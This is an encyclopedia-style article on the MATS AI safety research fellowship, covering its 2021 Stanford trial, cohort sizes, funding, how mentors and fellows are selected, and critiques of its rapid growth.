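# MATS: the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program

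## What MATS is and how it grew out of a Stanford trial

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It runs in Berkeley, California, and in London. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full time on a research project under an established researcher, and can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded work. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, started the program as a small trial in late 2021. In August 2026, the program's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gave the number of participants as 631.

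### The field and its shortage of supervisors

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than today's. Much of their work concerns alignment. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes alignment research as the search for ways to make and run AI systems that do what people intend, cause no damage along the way and stay under human control. In related fields, interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, and AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do. Others write tests for dangerous abilities, study how governments should regulate AI, or secure the computers it runs on.

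When MATS began, AI safety had few of the textbooks, taught degrees and professors that a newcomer to chemistry can rely on. In its 2022 call for applicants, SERI described alignment research as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosophy of science for a field whose members do not yet agree on the central problems or the right methods. Beginners in such a field cannot easily tell a promising project from a dead end, and most people with enough experience to judge have demanding research jobs. SERI therefore considered mentor time the program's limiting constraint. It gave each mentor's applicants hard selection questions, and would rather risk rejecting a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

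### What a fellow gets, and some terms

MATS calls its participants fellows, though older documents use the word scholars and some current pages use both. A mentor is an established researcher who sets or approves a fellow's project and meets the fellow at least weekly. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, together with their fellows. A research agenda is a line of research with its own view of which problem matters and how to attack it. A track is a broader area that groups several streams, and MATS lists seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founder & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. A cohort is one intake of fellows. MATS numbers its cohorts, with 1.0 being the trial of 2021–22 and 10.0 being Summer 2026. A number ending in .1 refers to the extension that follows a cohort.

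During the main program, each fellow receives $1,250 a week, housing or a housing allowance, lunches and dinners, a desk in a shared office and $2,000 a week of computing resources. Each fellow also works with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps scope the project, keep it moving and remove obstacles. The program includes seminars and workshops, and traditionally ends with a symposium where fellows present their work. MATS reports in *Summer 2022* that alumni rate their connections with peers as having had the largest impact on them years later.

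### The theory of change

SERI set out its reasoning in the 2022 call, and the outline has changed little since. It starts from the claim that many potential alignment researchers face ordinary obstacles that a program can remove: they know nobody who could mentor them, have no peers to discuss research with, lack money, or cannot take the risk of trying.

SERI held that working one to one with a mentor is the quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that many people learn less well from reading a curriculum alone. Fellows would start on the mentor's agenda, where they could be useful as research assistants. Later they would become researchers "capable of pursuing original agendas and mentoring further scholars", which would increase the supply of supervision. SERI offered no data for this, but some careers have followed the predicted path. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter of 2022–23,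 and Nina Panickssery, a fellow in the summer of 2023, both went on to mentor for MATS. Supervision is also less scarce than it was, and at least among people willing to mentor, the limit is now the number of places. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, in a cohort with room for about 80. For the summer of 2025, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and took on 57.

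The third part of the argument concerns what the fellows work on. Nobody knows which agenda is right, so SERI wanted to support many of them to "decorrelate failure". For example, if five agendas each have a one in ten chance of working and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. Ryan Kidd, who has led the program with Christian Smith since 2022, still reasons this way. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared MATS to an index fund with a broad portfolio and a few moonshots.

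How much protection this gives depends on how different the agendas are, which depends partly on how MATS chooses them. On another podcast, Into AI Safety, Kidd explained that MATS relies on a mentor selection committee, which it assembled from the experts its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), consulted for its own grants. The host, Jacob Haimes, saw it as a warning sign that mentor choices followed the funding so closely. Kidd disagreed. He said that MATS had discussed what research to support with the funder more in the early days, but had made its choices without consulting the funder for at least two and a half years. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about the funder's control, but it gives less assurance that the agendas are different, since a committee drawn from one circle of advisers may share blind spots even if the funder is not involved.

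*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* raises a different doubt, about the training. It argues that independent alignment researchers need to be better at philosophy of science, epistemology and research methodology than researchers elsewhere, because the field is pre-paradigmatic and the concept of risk is poorly understood. SERI holds the same premise, but the letter draws a more demanding conclusion from it. Apprenticeship passes on a mentor's habits, and in an unsettled field those habits may be what most needs questioning.

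### The trial of 2021–22

The first version of MATS was far narrower than the present one. SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, posted in December 2021, described the goal as increasing the number of people working on alignment theory. In a comment on the announcement, SERI explained that alignment theory meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the only mentor. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop ran the program.

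Kidd was one of the participants. By his account, they all came from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, an online introduction to the field started by a group in Cambridge that later became BlueDot Impact. They began with a part-time online reading group that lasted six weeks. Each participant then chose a piece of research from a set Hubinger had picked, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, and wrote a post that distilled and expanded on it. SERI planned to publish these posts, the first outputs of MATS, between 7 and 17 December. They also served as an entrance test, because Hubinger used them to decide which participants would go on to new research with a mentor. SERI also asked readers to comment and vote, and invited researchers Hubinger knew to take on a participant whose post they liked.

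The sources differ on how many people took part. SERI expected 10 to 15 posts, one per participant. Kidd remembers that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals", who spent two months on research projects after the reading group. The most likely explanation is that a larger group did the reading and writing, and the five who passed Hubinger's test made up what MATS now counts as its first cohort.

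### The handover and the first open cohorts

Kidd had done a physics PhD in Australia and had run a local effective altruism group for several years. During the trial he traveled to Berkeley, met the organizers and gave them recommendations for the program, and they invited him to help run the next round. The founders soon left, Zhang to start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Warlop after one more program. Christian Smith, who had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, joined shortly afterwards. He and Kidd have run MATS ever since, for most of that time as co-executive directors. MATS's current staff page lists Kidd as chief executive and president and Smith as chief operating officer. It calls both of them co-founders, which is true of today's organization but not of the Stanford trial.

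The first cohort open to general applicants ran in the summer of 2022. SERI named six mentors in the call for applications: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS now gives the number as seven, so one more presumably joined later. Applicants answered questions written by each mentor. Those selected read part time for four weeks, did a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to test whether the two suited each other, and then spent eight weeks in Berkeley. Thirty-one fellows took part, up from five in the trial.

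The winter cohort of 2022–23 nearly doubled that. SERI listed 17 mentors for it, including Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Nate Soares, Victoria Krakovna and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work ranged from studying the internals of trained networks to pure mathematics. Outstanding applicants could also propose their own agenda. According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, 58 fellows attended, and the program hired its first Scholar Support staff, who coached fellows on research strategy and helped them past obstacles. Research managers now do that job. It was separated from mentoring partly because fellows might tell a coach about problems they would hide from the person evaluating them.

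The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded many new AI safety projects in 2022, collapsed that November. A few weeks earlier, SERI was still suggesting FTX's Future Fund to applicants as a possible source of support after the program. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS never took FTX money, and he counts it among the few projects of that period to have survived. He credits this partly to ordinary institutional practices, such as having a human resources department and a community health policy, but more to the effort to understand how funders made decisions.

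### From sponsored project to independent charity

SERI could not fund the program itself. By autumn 2022 it was running MATS jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risks. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund, paid the fellows. BERI was also the fiscal sponsor, which meant it received donations on behalf of MATS, which did not yet have charitable status.

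That arrangement ended around the start of 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. MATS Research is now a US public charity with its own board. Its exact date of incorporation is not entirely clear. MATS's page about the Summer 2024 cohort places incorporation in that period, but its published filings include a tax notice for 2023. The legal entity may have existed on paper in 2023 and taken over running the program during 2024, which would fit both sources and the $1.5 million that BERI passed to MATS in the first half of 2024.

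MATS expanded to London gradually. In 2022, London was already a possible place for fellows to continue their work after Berkeley. MATS reports that its leaders co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers and organizations, in September 2023, partly to give fellows on the extension somewhere to work. The call for winter 2024–25 still listed only Berkeley as the site of the main program. By March 2025, when MATS (2025) advertised the next cohort on a mailing list for theoretical computer scientists, the fellowship operated in both cities. MATS now has research managers in London and a British subsidiary whose sole member is the American charity.

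In 2021 and 2022, MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", ML being machine learning, which suited a program about alignment theory. By late 2023 the name had gained an ampersand, as in MATS's *ML/AI Safety Research Program* (2023), and the organization's Substack page still uses "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The new name also covers fellows who do experiments, who had become numerous by then. In its recent calls, the organization mostly writes "MATS" or "MATS Research".

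### The cohorts in numbers

The program stayed at around 60 fellows for three cohorts, from winter 2022–23 to winter 2023–24, the last of which had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. It then grew quickly, and in 2026 it also moved from two cohorts a year to three. MATS presented its first autumn cohort, that year, as a way to expand capacity for both research and training, and opened the Founder & Field-Building and Biosecurity tracks with it. The table gives the dates of the full-time research phase, excluding the online reading that preceded it in the early cohorts, and a dash marks a gap in the published record. The 2025 dates come from MATS's calls for the winter and summer cohorts.

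| Cohort | Research phase | Fellows | Mentors | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Winter 2021–22 (trial) | About two months; exact dates – | 5 | 1 | Kidd on Into AI Safety |
| 2.0, Summer 2022 | 25 July to 16 September 2022 | 31 | 7 | MATS |
| 3.0, Winter 2022–23 | 3 January to 24 February 2023 | 58 | 17 | MATS |
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | Eight weeks; exact dates – | 60 | 15 | MATS |
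| 5.0, Winter 2023–24 | 8 January to 17 March 2024 | 63 | 20 | MATS |
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | Ten weeks; exact dates – | About 90 | 40 | MATS |
| 7.0, Winter 2024–25 | 6 January to 14 March 2025 | About 80 (planned) | 55 (a reader's count) | MATS |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 16 June to 22 August 2025 | 98 | 57 | MATS |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | Twelve weeks; exact dates – | – | – | – |
| 10.0, Summer 2026 | June to August 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | MATS |
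| Autumn 2026 | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | – | – | – |

The third column adds up to about 485 places for the first eight cohorts, which does not match the totals MATS publishes. MATS cited more than 450 researchers in its call for Winter 2026 and 446 fellows in its call for Summer 2026 a few months later. The introduction to Kidd's January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution also gives 446 alumni. Part of the gap must come from people who attended twice. Thomas Larsen, for example, took two places by working with John Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter. The rounded figures for 6.0 and 7.0 could account for some of the rest.

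By August 2026 the total had risen to 631, from 446 in January, mostly because two more cohorts had taken part. If all 120 places in Summer 2026 went to new people, Winter 2026 would have had only about 65 newcomers, fewer than the 98 fellows of the cohort before. In that case, either the Winter cohort was small, many of its members were returning, or the way of counting changed. MATS advertises 631 alumni, but its home page gives the same number for people who have participated, some of whom had barely finished the summer program.

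In 2024 MATS surveyed people from the first four cohorts and reported that the 72 who answered were 46% of them, which implies a total of between 155 and 158. The table gives 154, so its early figures are evidently accurate to within a few people, although the survey seems to have counted places rather than individuals, given that Larsen filled two of them.

### The objection to building a mass movement

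By 2023, critics within the field were accusing programs like MATS of trying to expand AI safety too fast. They argued that the programs produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or further training for, supplied the AI industry with talented people who would end up making systems more powerful, and diluted the field's thinking with newcomers who were naive or too ready to defer. In May 2023, MATS published a reply by Kidd, who accepted that all three concerns were real and responded to each.

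Kidd pointed out that alumni were creating jobs. Three had already started teams or organizations that were hiring: a group at MIRI, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. He expected interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. He added that alumni who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills for a later move. That last standard is generous, since few outcomes would fail it. Kidd has since been franker about the timing, telling Into AI Safety that everyone came to the Bay Area for the summer in 2022 and "very few people got jobs". He thought it was about two years too soon.

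Kidd answered the concern about capabilities, the field's word for making AI more powerful, by saying that the program mostly redirected people who were already headed for AI. The median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community, paid much less than an industry internship, and required background knowledge at the level of the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Kidd also estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. By that estimate, if a cohort of 60 produced 5 capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, the other 55 would outweigh them at least 55 times over. But this is his own estimate, and it compares only median researchers. If a few exceptional people drive most progress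 in AI, the main risk is that one outstanding fellow goes into capabilities work, which the estimate doesn't account for.

Kidd's reply to the charge of deference was the most practical. A month into the in-person phase, fellows had to write a research plan explaining the threat they were addressing and how their project would help. They could change mentors, and several had. MATS mixed the streams in its housing and discussion groups so that fellows would meet people who disagreed with their mentor, and told them to "download but don't defer". These measures are sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence of their effect.

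Some of the defenses have since weakened. MATS no longer requires prior AI safety experience, and it now seeks out people the usual routes overlook, including technical researchers with no background in machine learning. It is harder to argue that these applicants would have gone into AI anyway. The cohorts have doubled in size since the summer of 2023, and MATS runs three a year. In the discussion under Kidd's post, MATS acknowledged that whether this is too fast depends largely on how soon powerful AI arrives. It wrote that if powerful AI is a long way off, careful serial research is more prudent and rapid growth is a risk, but if it is near, many people need to work in parallel. By January 2026 Kidd's central estimate for human-level AI was around 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028, and he argued for preparing for the earlier dates.

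## How mentors are chosen and how their streams run

MATS has more willing mentors than places, so it chooses its mentors first and its fellows afterwards. Mentors decide which applicants they want, how closely to supervise them and, in many streams, what the research question will be. The choice of mentors therefore determines much of what a cohort does. In a post about the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS called this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, the advisors judge mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS staff oversee every step, but they are not experts in every branch of AI safety and depend on the advisors to tell good research from bad.

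### Selection by the leadership, up to 2024

Through the winter of 2023–24, the leaders of MATS chose the mentors themselves from people who had filled in an expression of interest. They considered how far a person's research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, what experts they trusted thought of it, and how much research and mentoring the person had done. They also gave credit to unusual agendas that might open up a new approach if the existing ones failed. They asked what the person would do without MATS, since a mentor whose university already supplies plenty of students gains little from the program. They also considered how each choice would affect the make-up of the field. MATS pointed out that a cohort of about 60 was large compared with a field of about 500 technical researchers, so too many mentors of one kind could skew the whole field's make-up.

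The leaders gave each place to the mentor with whom they thought one more fellow would add most, up to the number that mentor wanted. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues gave the example that an experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new mentor got one, but a new mentor's first fellow might add more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

This method relied heavily on the judgment of a few people. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS announced it would set up an advisory board of senior researchers to improve its decisions and make it accountable to more people.

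### The round for winter 2024–25

The first round with advisors began with an application form in which prospective mentors described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they expected to take. The 87 applicants asked for an average of about 2.6 fellows each.

MATS listed about 100 candidate advisors and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. These advisors came from nonprofit research groups, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grant-making organizations. Most rated only applicants in areas they knew. For each applicant, an advisor could give a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, a confidence level, a note on any conflict of interest and free-text comments. The median applicant had four reviewers, and everyone had at least three except one late applicant,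 who had one.

MATS then averaged the scores, taking account of confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, it accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. From those between 5 and 7, it chose some who would make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its group of advisors had biases. For neglected research areas, it paid special attention to specialists' scores.

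An average advisor score of 7 or above was normally enough to decide an application, while between 5 and 7 MATS staff used their own judgment about the mix. Each average came from about four scores, so one advisor could easily move an applicant from the first group to the second. For example, scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6 average 7, but changing one 7 to a 5 lowers the average to 6.5.

MATS set the cut-offs partly so that the accepted mentors would have room for about 80 fellows, the number it planned to admit, so a bigger budget would presumably have lowered them. It decided the size of each stream using the advisors' scores and recommended stream sizes and, for returning mentors, ratings from past fellows and research managers.

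MATS also accepted one very prominent researcher who expressed interest after it had expected to settle the numbers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it gave the unused places to other mentors and added people from a waiting list, again considering scores and diversity. It still fell slightly short and admitted 77 fellows.

MATS's published breakdown shows 38 accepted mentors. Interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, with 7 of 24 accepted, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. MATS had said after the previous winter that it wanted a smaller share of interpretability, so the advisors' scores may not be the only reason for the low rate.

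### The argument over anonymous advisors

MATS at first kept the advisors' names private. A reader of its post objected that statistics about the advisors' fields and employers gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and that names would create accountability. MATS replied that anonymity let advisors rate honestly without fear of reprisal, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public.

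MATS later did that. Ten of the twelve agreed: Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Marius Hobbhahn, Alex Lawsen, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. The list supports the reader's point, because at least four of the ten, Perez, Sharkey, Hobbhahn and Nanda, have been MATS mentors themselves, which the statistics did not show. MATS ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves and asked them to declare other conflicts. But when mentor applicants want nearly three times as many fellows as there are places, a mentor who rates other mentors is also rating competitors.

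A second difficulty is that some fields had few advisors. Only one of the twelve worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and rational action. If MATS gave that advisor's scores extra weight, as its rule for neglected areas implies, one person could largely decide which mentors in that field were accepted.

In the same exchange, MATS wrote that the integrity of the process depended on its editors, "the MATS team and our primary funders". This seems to conflict with Kidd's statement that MATS had long chosen mentors without consulting its main funder. Perhaps the funders judge whether the process is sound and leave the choice of mentors to MATS, but MATS did not say so.

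### Falling acceptance rates and later changes

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in the summer of 2022, but 27% of applicants for the winter of 2026. In between, it accepted 38 mentors for winter 2024–25, or 44% of applicants, and 57 for summer 2025, or about half. These last two rates are rough because some streams have several mentors and MATS does not always count them the same way. If MATS accepted about 57 mentors again for winter 2026, roughly 210 people applied.

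A low acceptance rate means that more people want to be mentors, not necessarily that mentors are better than they were, since some of the new applicants may be weaker than the researchers MATS approached in 2022. The advisors have far more applicants to choose from, but mistakes in their ratings do more harm because more good applicants now miss out.

The known changes to the procedure since 2024 are small. MATS said it would use nearly the same process for summer 2025, and added five advisors: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Oesterheld and Clifton had also been mentors. By August 2026, MATS was taking mentor applications for its winter and summer 2027 cohorts together, which gives it more time to plan than choosing mentors one cohort at a time.

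MATS had four fellows per mentor in the summer of 2023 but planned for only 1.2 in the summer of 2026. Many mentors now supervise together in large groups, so the lower ratio does not mean that nearly every fellow has their own mentor. Some individuals also supervise far more fellows than average. Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream and selects its fellows through his own trial phase, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

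### Who sets the question

MATS (2026) described its mentorship as "intentionally varied" in a guide for applicants. Mentors differ in how much they let fellows decide and in whether they discuss technical details or only the broad direction. Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 fellows and found that about a quarter had total control over their research direction, about a quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. About half said their mentor discussed only the high-level side of the project.

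The listings that MATS published for Autumn 2026 show how these differences work out in particular streams.

| Stream | Who chooses the question | Mentor time |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors set the direction, and fellows decide how to pursue it | One hour a week, with replies to messages within a day |
| Physical defenses against engineered pathogens | Fellows choose from a short list after talking it over with the mentors | One meeting of 30 to 60 minutes a week |
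| AI for biosecurity | The fellow, if the mentor agrees | Two meetings of 30 minutes a week |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow together, within the center's goals | At least one hour a week, and often two or three |
| Anthropic | Researchers and fellows pitch projects, fellows state preferences, and the stream assigns them | A weekly project meeting |

Some mentors assign their fellows a project. The cybersecurity stream, for example, comes from Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to real attacks and holds data about them that nobody else has. It wants fellows to turn the data into realistic tests of defensive skill, a project outsiders could hardly have designed. Fellows who are assigned a project can start quickly and know that somebody wants the result, but a poor choice by the mentor can waste the whole ten weeks. They also get less practice in choosing questions,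 although MATS counts "taste", or judgment about what to work on, among the three qualities it tries to develop. Mentors who set the direction do not always have a project ready. Applicants to a stream on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, were told that its mentors did not yet know exactly what the project would be in September.

**Projects the fellow chooses.** The biosecurity mentor in the third row of the table lists some themes, such as detecting outbreaks early and designing medical countermeasures faster, but welcomes other ideas. Fellows can explore several projects in the first week before settling on one. The mentor offers strategic advice from experience in epidemiology and American research policy, but tells applicants, "I will not debug code." This suits people who already have the technical skills and an idea worth testing. Someone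 who lacks either could spend weeks finding that out, because the mentor's one hour of advice a week does not cover technical problems.

Fellows in earlier cohorts had this trouble. After the winter of 2023–24, one told MATS that the research direction had been left so open that "I was mostly on my own". Another liked the freedom a hands-off mentor gave but wanted more involvement, and got help from another fellow and a research manager. Other streams limit the risk by narrowing the choice of topic early. The mentors working on pathogens offer a short list of topics, and Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, aimed in summer 2026 to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week. He also offered more time than most mentors, with an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting every week.

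The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, hosts its MATS fellows in its own office instead of the MATS one. ARC pairs each fellow with a suitable mentor, and the two agree on a project that fits ARC's goals and the fellow's interests. Most fellows work on more than one project, and some have more than one mentor. ARC expects them to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Because many people at ARC work on the same problem, fellows can ask others for help when their mentor is busy.

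Fellows who spend their working days with a group committed to one agenda have less contact with the rest of the cohort, though they can still meet the others at meals and events. This is a drawback because other fellows are among the things participants value most, and because contact with people who disagree with one's mentor was part of Kidd's answer to the worry about deference.

Applicants to the Anthropic stream apply to all of its mentors at once. MATS's *Anthropic* lists eleven mentors, all employees of the AI company Anthropic, with interests from attacks on AI systems to the welfare of the models themselves. At the start of the program, the company holds a session where researchers pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects and look for early signs of failure before they submit their preferences. From the second week, they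 work on the project the stream assigns them. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor, gives most of the feedback and makes the main decisions, and other researchers can join as co-mentors. Some teams also meet every day without a mentor.

The trial week gives fellows and mentors information that an application form cannot, and the rule about the primary mentor makes it clear who is responsible. But the week takes up one of the program's ten weeks and is only long enough to expose the most obvious flaws. Fellows accept their place before they know who will supervise them, and if many want the same project, some will end up with one they ranked lower. Eleven mentors from one company are also likely to share assumptions about the company and about which problems matter, so they add less variety to the MATS portfolio than eleven separate streams would.

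The "megastream" of summer 2026 was an earlier, broader version of the Anthropic stream. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations pitched projects in the same session, and applicants could name mentors they particularly wanted. MATS still lists both streams on its page about empirical research, but only the Anthropic stream appears among the Autumn 2026 streams.

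### How much time mentors give, and whether it matters

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Two of the Autumn 2026 biosecurity streams offer one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes by default, which could be less than the promised hour. In one of them, which focuses on modeling the value of measures against pandemics, fellows also work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student from the mentor's group, who gives them feedback roughly every week.

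Contact has been higher than the minimum. Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and an average of three, so a minority of mentors must have given much more time than the rest. Even three hours is less than a tenth of a 40-hour week, which explains why MATS puts so much effort into other sources of help. Fellows that winter rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest chose their peers.

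Alumni who had more time to reflect gave similar answers in MATS's 2024 alumni survey. Of those surveyed, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value they got, and 82% said the same of their peers. Less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The most valuable mentors had more of both, and several were safety researchers at large AI companies. MATS published no figures for this comparison, and it cannot separate the effect of a mentor's experience from that of working for a well-known employer, whose staff can also help fellows find jobs.

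The finding still creates a problem for selection. If experienced mentors are better, the simplest policy is to keep inviting them back, but new mentors can only gain experience by taking on fellows. MATS was fairly bold in the winter of 2023–24, when 16 of its 23 listed mentors were new. It gives newcomers small streams, which limits the harm if one of them does badly.

### What mentors get out of it

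Mentoring takes time that researchers would mostly have spent on their own work. In the survey MATS ran after that same winter, 95% of mentors said one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would also have taken time from the fellows they already had. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending the role at 8.2 out of 10.

The benefits mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Far fewer mentors found that the program had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

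One mentor credited the program with a line of work on steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, found a researcher to hire through an earlier cohort. Recruitment is also an attraction for the larger organizations, since people from the Anthropic stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

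Mentors also estimated that their own mentoring had improved by 18% on average, though this self-assessment is hard to interpret. After a winter at MATS, one mentor planned to take two or three interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, instead of the one or two that had seemed manageable before. The mentor guessed that the program had brought this forward by three to six months.

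## How applicants are admitted and matched with mentors

Mentors decide which fellows join their streams, and in the first open cohorts they did almost all of the selection. MATS now runs the early rounds. For Summer 2026, language models screened and scored about 2,200 applications, and roughly 800 people went on to apply to individual mentors.

### When every mentor set the questions

For the summer of 2022, SERI asked each mentor to write questions that would be enough to identify candidates they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions separately. Only people who did well in the two-week sprint that followed got a place in Berkeley. A reader commenting on the SERI announcement warned that this requirement would put off cautious students, who could not risk a summer plan falling through. The reader suggested several shorter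 sprints with different mentors, like the laboratory rotations in some PhD programs, or a paid project for anyone who ended up without a mentor.

The method changed little at first. In *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the organizers wrote that they would judge applications mainly on answers to mentors' questions and on earlier research, and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

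By Summer 2024 applicants could choose from 40 mentors, and answering the mentors' questions could take days. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered questions for 13 mentors and got interview offers from three of them, plus nine from other mentors. The applicant eventually accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. The whole process took 31 hours. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the applicant thought that machine-learning research close to a mentor's current interests counted far more than any other experience. After the interviews, mentors sent ranked lists to MATS, which invited the people at the top and moved down the lists as others declined.

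This applicant had an unusually strong record and received five offers, so the account is not typical, but it suggests that many of the written answers made little difference. MATS had already begun to look for tests that mentors could share. After the winter of 2023–24, it planned to check more applicants' software engineering skills before mentors considered those applicants.

### The present stages

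MATS has described its admissions process for Winter 2027, for which applications closed on 6 September 2026. In the first stage, applicants choose one or more tracks, describe their background, write two answers of about 200 to 600 words and name two referees. Some tracks have up to three additional questions. Applicants also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

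The second stage depends on the track. Empirical applicants take one or two standard tests, which cover technical skill and research taste. The coding test takes three to five hours. Those who pass choose streams, rank them and answer each stream's questions. Applicants to the other six tracks go straight to choosing streams. MATS contacts referees for only some of the people who get this far.

At the third stage, mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to supervise. MATS then matches applicants with mentors using both sides' rankings. In 2024, if two mentors had ranked the same person first, MATS would have had to wait for that person to choose before the other mentor's place became free. Knowing the applicant's preference in advance allows MATS to fill both places at once. MATS does not say how it resolves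 conflicts between the two sets of rankings.

Applicants now write answers for particular streams only after they pass MATS's central tests, which saves them and the mentors a good deal of work. However, mentors never see applicants who fail those tests, even if an applicant has an unusual skill that a mentor needs.

### Neel Nanda's five-week trial

Nanda's interpretability stream has its own admissions process, which opens a few weeks before the others. He described it in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, his 2025 call for the Winter 2026 cohort. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they learned. He invites about 32 of them to a paid online trial called the exploration phase. They study part time and try small projects for three weeks, then work full time in pairs on a two-week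 research sprint. The roughly eight people with the best sprints go on to the research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for the following round, with a trial from 2 February to 6 March 2026.

Nanda asks so much of applicants because he wants to find the most promising people, not only those with the best credentials. Five of his eight fellows in Summer 2025 had almost no previous experience in interpretability. He encourages applicants to use language models because he wants to see how well they work with the tools they would really use. For the general Summer 2026 application, by contrast, MATS barred language models except where a form or test expressly allowed them.

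About three in four people in the trial do not go on to the research phase, so the worry about cautious students from 2022 also applies here. Nanda acknowledges that the competition is stressful and that the trial is hard to combine with a full-time job, but he has tried to make it worthwhile. In Summer 2025, five people found other MATS mentors through the trial, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprints. The median participant rated the trial as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

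Kidd told Haimes that the work test was extremely good at finding very good people. That is plausible, since five weeks of research should reveal more than a résumé. But neither Kidd nor Nanda has published a comparison with fellows chosen in other ways, and by the end of the trial Nanda has also taught the people he is judging.

### Acceptance rates and the Summer 2026 funnel

In the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd gave the acceptance rate as 33% in Summer 2022 and 4.3% in Summer 2025. The 4.3% rate includes everyone who began an application; among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. With 31 fellows in 2022 and 98 in 2025, the rates he gave would imply about 95 applicants in 2022 and 2,300 in 2025.

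Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks "the best people" rather than those for whom the program would make the largest difference. It wants fellows who will soon be able to lead research and supervise others. This fits its original aim of increasing the supply of mentors, but it means many fellows would probably have done well without the program.

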